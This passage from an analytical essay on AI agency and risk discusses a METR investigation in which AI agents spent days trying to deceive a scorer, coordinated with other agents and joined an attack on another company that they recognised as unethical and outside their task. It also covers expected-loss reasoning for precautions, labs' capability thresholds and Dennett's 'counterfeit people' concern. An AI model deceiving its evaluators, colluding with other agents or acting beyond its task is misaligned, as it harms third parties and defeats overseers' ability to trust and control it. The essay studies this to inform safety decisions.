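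| To fool the scorer | Go on after getting the answers, and stop where there was nothing to learn about it | They went on, and activity fell when they learned nothing useful |

The first row is strong evidence against the original assumption. The last row is weaker evidence than it looks, because a large share of the agents stopped running at about the same time, for reasons METR could not establish. That would have reduced activity regardless of the agents' goals.

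The best evidence for the attribution is a mistake the agents made. They had read that the scorer would check how they obtained each answer and reject any they got by cheating, so they spent days working to deceive it. OpenAI had not set up this check, and the agents could have submitted their answers and received full marks. Nobody who knew only the facts about the scorer would have predicted those days of work. We can make sense of them by attributing a false belief to the agents and tracing it to what they had read, which is how Dennett said we should treat false beliefs.

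One rival explanation remains possible. Some agents may have been doing what their neighbours asked, with little interest of their own in the scorer. METR mentions a researcher's remark that the agents' training had included cooperating with other agents in some cases, and agents that joined the group received requests and assignments from it. Of the 533 agents already in contact at least four hours before the attack began, over 90 per cent soon took part. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, reports in a summary of the same findings that the most common reason the agents gave was learning about the scorer. Other reasons included finding solutions to particular problems and gaining access that the whole group could use. Gaining access is a small example of premise 3, since access is useful for almost anything.

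Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by convincing similar agents that nobody would check how they got their answers. Agents that wanted to fool the scorer would then have no reason to attack anyone, while agents that followed their neighbours' requests might still join in. This is the same kind of test as moving the mouse's cheese. METR had no access to the model behind about 95 per cent of the activity, so it could not run the test on that model. It also had to leave much of the reading to AI systems that it describes as often unreliable.

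How we explain the agents' behaviour affects what we should expect next. If they wanted to pass a test by any means, they are most dangerous when they are being scored, and better tests would remove part of the danger. If they help any group of agents that asks, letting them communicate is dangerous whatever the task. If they sought access for its own sake, they would be dangerous almost anywhere. METR's investigation did not cover whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants future investigations to examine this, and whether particular training caused the behaviour. Those are Shah's two requests, for evidence from new conditions and for an explanation of why the pattern should continue there.

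The incident is a warning for anyone who hopes that separate, bounded agents will stay separate, although these agents had far larger budgets and much more freedom than Drexler's services would. METR says that agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task but joined anyway. This supports Soares's claim that we can predict little about what a system will do from its knowledge of what is right. The incident doesn't support his prediction of a sudden turn, because METR studied five days of bad behaviour, not a change in the agents' abilities.

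### Acting without a verdict

People who have to decide what to do about a system often can't wait until these questions are settled. They need to know how likely the system is to do harm, how bad the harm would be and what it would take to prevent it, but seldom whether the system is intelligent.

Suppose that taking precautions against a system that turns out to be safe causes a loss of 1 unit, and that failing to take them against a dangerous one causes a loss of 99. If the probability of danger is *p*, the expected loss is 1 − *p* with precautions and 99*p* without them. Precautions are therefore better when 99*p* is greater than 1 − *p*, which is when *p* is above 1 per cent.

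| Probability of danger | Expected cost of doing nothing | Expected cost of precautions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 5% | 4.95 | 0.95 |
| 20% | 19.80 | 0.80 |

If a missed danger does *R* times as much harm as a false alarm, precautions are worthwhile when the probability of danger is above 1/(1 + *R*). This assumes that precautions work perfectly. If they prevented only half of the harm, the threshold would rise to about 2 per cent. If a false alarm did ten times as much harm, for example by delaying a useful medicine, perfect precautions would be worthwhile only above about 9 per cent.

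A system can be a borderline case of intelligence without having a 50 per cent chance of being dangerous. Two engineers may agree that there is no right answer to whether a payroll agent is intelligent, and also that it has a 3 per cent chance of emptying the firm's bank account if they give it the password. The second judgement is the one they need when deciding whether to do so. The same agent may also need precautions in one job and not in another, even though it is equally intelligent in both.

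The formula leads to strange conclusions when the possible loss is enormous. If a missed danger is a million times as bad as a false alarm, any probability above about one in a million justifies precautions, and few people can tell whether a probability is one in a million or one in a billion. Boddy and Joseph cite scholars who hold that even small probabilities of catastrophe justify strict limits on AI agents. Soares rejects arguments from tiny probabilities and high stakes because he thinks the chance of disaster is very large. His position is easier to defend in one respect, since evidence can change an estimate of a large probability, while almost no evidence would persuade someone to ignore a tiny one.

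### The laboratories' thresholds

AI companies have dealt with borderline cases by choosing thresholds in advance. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model counts as "High" in an area if it could make existing routes to severe harm substantially easier, and as "Critical" if it could open up new ones. High models need safeguards before release, and Critical models need them during development too. These thresholds are more like the age of legal adulthood than an atomic number, because the company could have set them elsewhere. Once it has set them, though, it can be wrong about whether a model has crossed one.

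On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI also paused internal work on the model that did not meet stricter controls, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*. It confirmed the classification on 1 September. Anthropic had reasoned similarly in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections because it could not rule out that the model needed them, though it had not decided that the model did.

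In both cases, the company acted on a possibility, which is the better choice under the calculation when a missed danger would be much worse than a false alarm. But "cannot rule out" could mean a probability of 2 per cent or 60 per cent, so an outsider can't tell whether the company is being cautious or is nearly certain. Taken literally, the phrase would also cover almost every capable model, since no set of tests reduces a risk to zero. It is usable as a rule only if the company says beforehand which results would be enough to rule the danger out.

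A fixed threshold has drawbacks that a sliding scale avoids. Models just above and just below it may be almost equally dangerous and still get very different treatment, and a developer in a hurry has a reason to prefer tests that put its model just below. But everyone can see when a company breaks a rule based on a fixed threshold, while it is much harder to show that a company gave slightly too little weight to a slightly increased risk.

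These frameworks fit neither of Oldenburg's groups. They treat cybersecurity and biology separately, as a pluralist would, but their purpose is to prevent catastrophes. They also barely address a model's goals. A threshold based on what a model could do if asked would not have been enough for OpenAI to predict that its agents would attack another company without being asked. Predicting that requires evidence about goals as well as abilities, and the stance view is most useful for this kind of prediction.

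### Counterfeit people

Dennett worried about a different danger near the end of his life. In "The Problem With Counterfeit People", an essay for *The Atlantic* in May 2023, he warned that anyone could now use AI to create convincing imitations of people. He compared them to counterfeit money, which harms even those who never handle it because it makes everyone less willing to trust real money. He feared that if people can no longer tell whether they are dealing with another person, they will lose the trust that democracy depends on. He wanted companies to mark AI output so that devices could detect it, as many printers and copiers detect banknotes, and he wanted severe penalties for anyone who made or passed on counterfeit people.

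Dennett's warning follows from his own theory. We adopt the intentional stance toward anything that seems to talk sensibly, and he thought even experts find this almost impossible to resist. Weizenbaum's secretary wanted privacy while she talked to a program of about 200 lines. The stance is justified when it predicts well, but conversation leads us to adopt it long before we have made any predictions to check.

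In METR's report, agents greeted the discovery of others like themselves with "OH MY GOD!", and some gave up their own chances of success to help the group. It is hard to read this without picturing excited, loyal colleagues. However, the agents learned to write from people, so they might use the same words whatever was going on inside them. The willingness of some to risk their own scores is better evidence, because it is something they did and we would not have predicted it if each agent had cared only about its own test.

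A counterfeit person doesn't have to be intelligent by any definition, or have goals of its own. A payroll clerk might get a call from a program that sounds exactly like the managing director and asks for next month's salaries to go to a new account. People could disagree about whether the program understands what it is saying. The clerk only needs to find out whether the caller is the managing director, and can do that by calling back on a number the firm already has.
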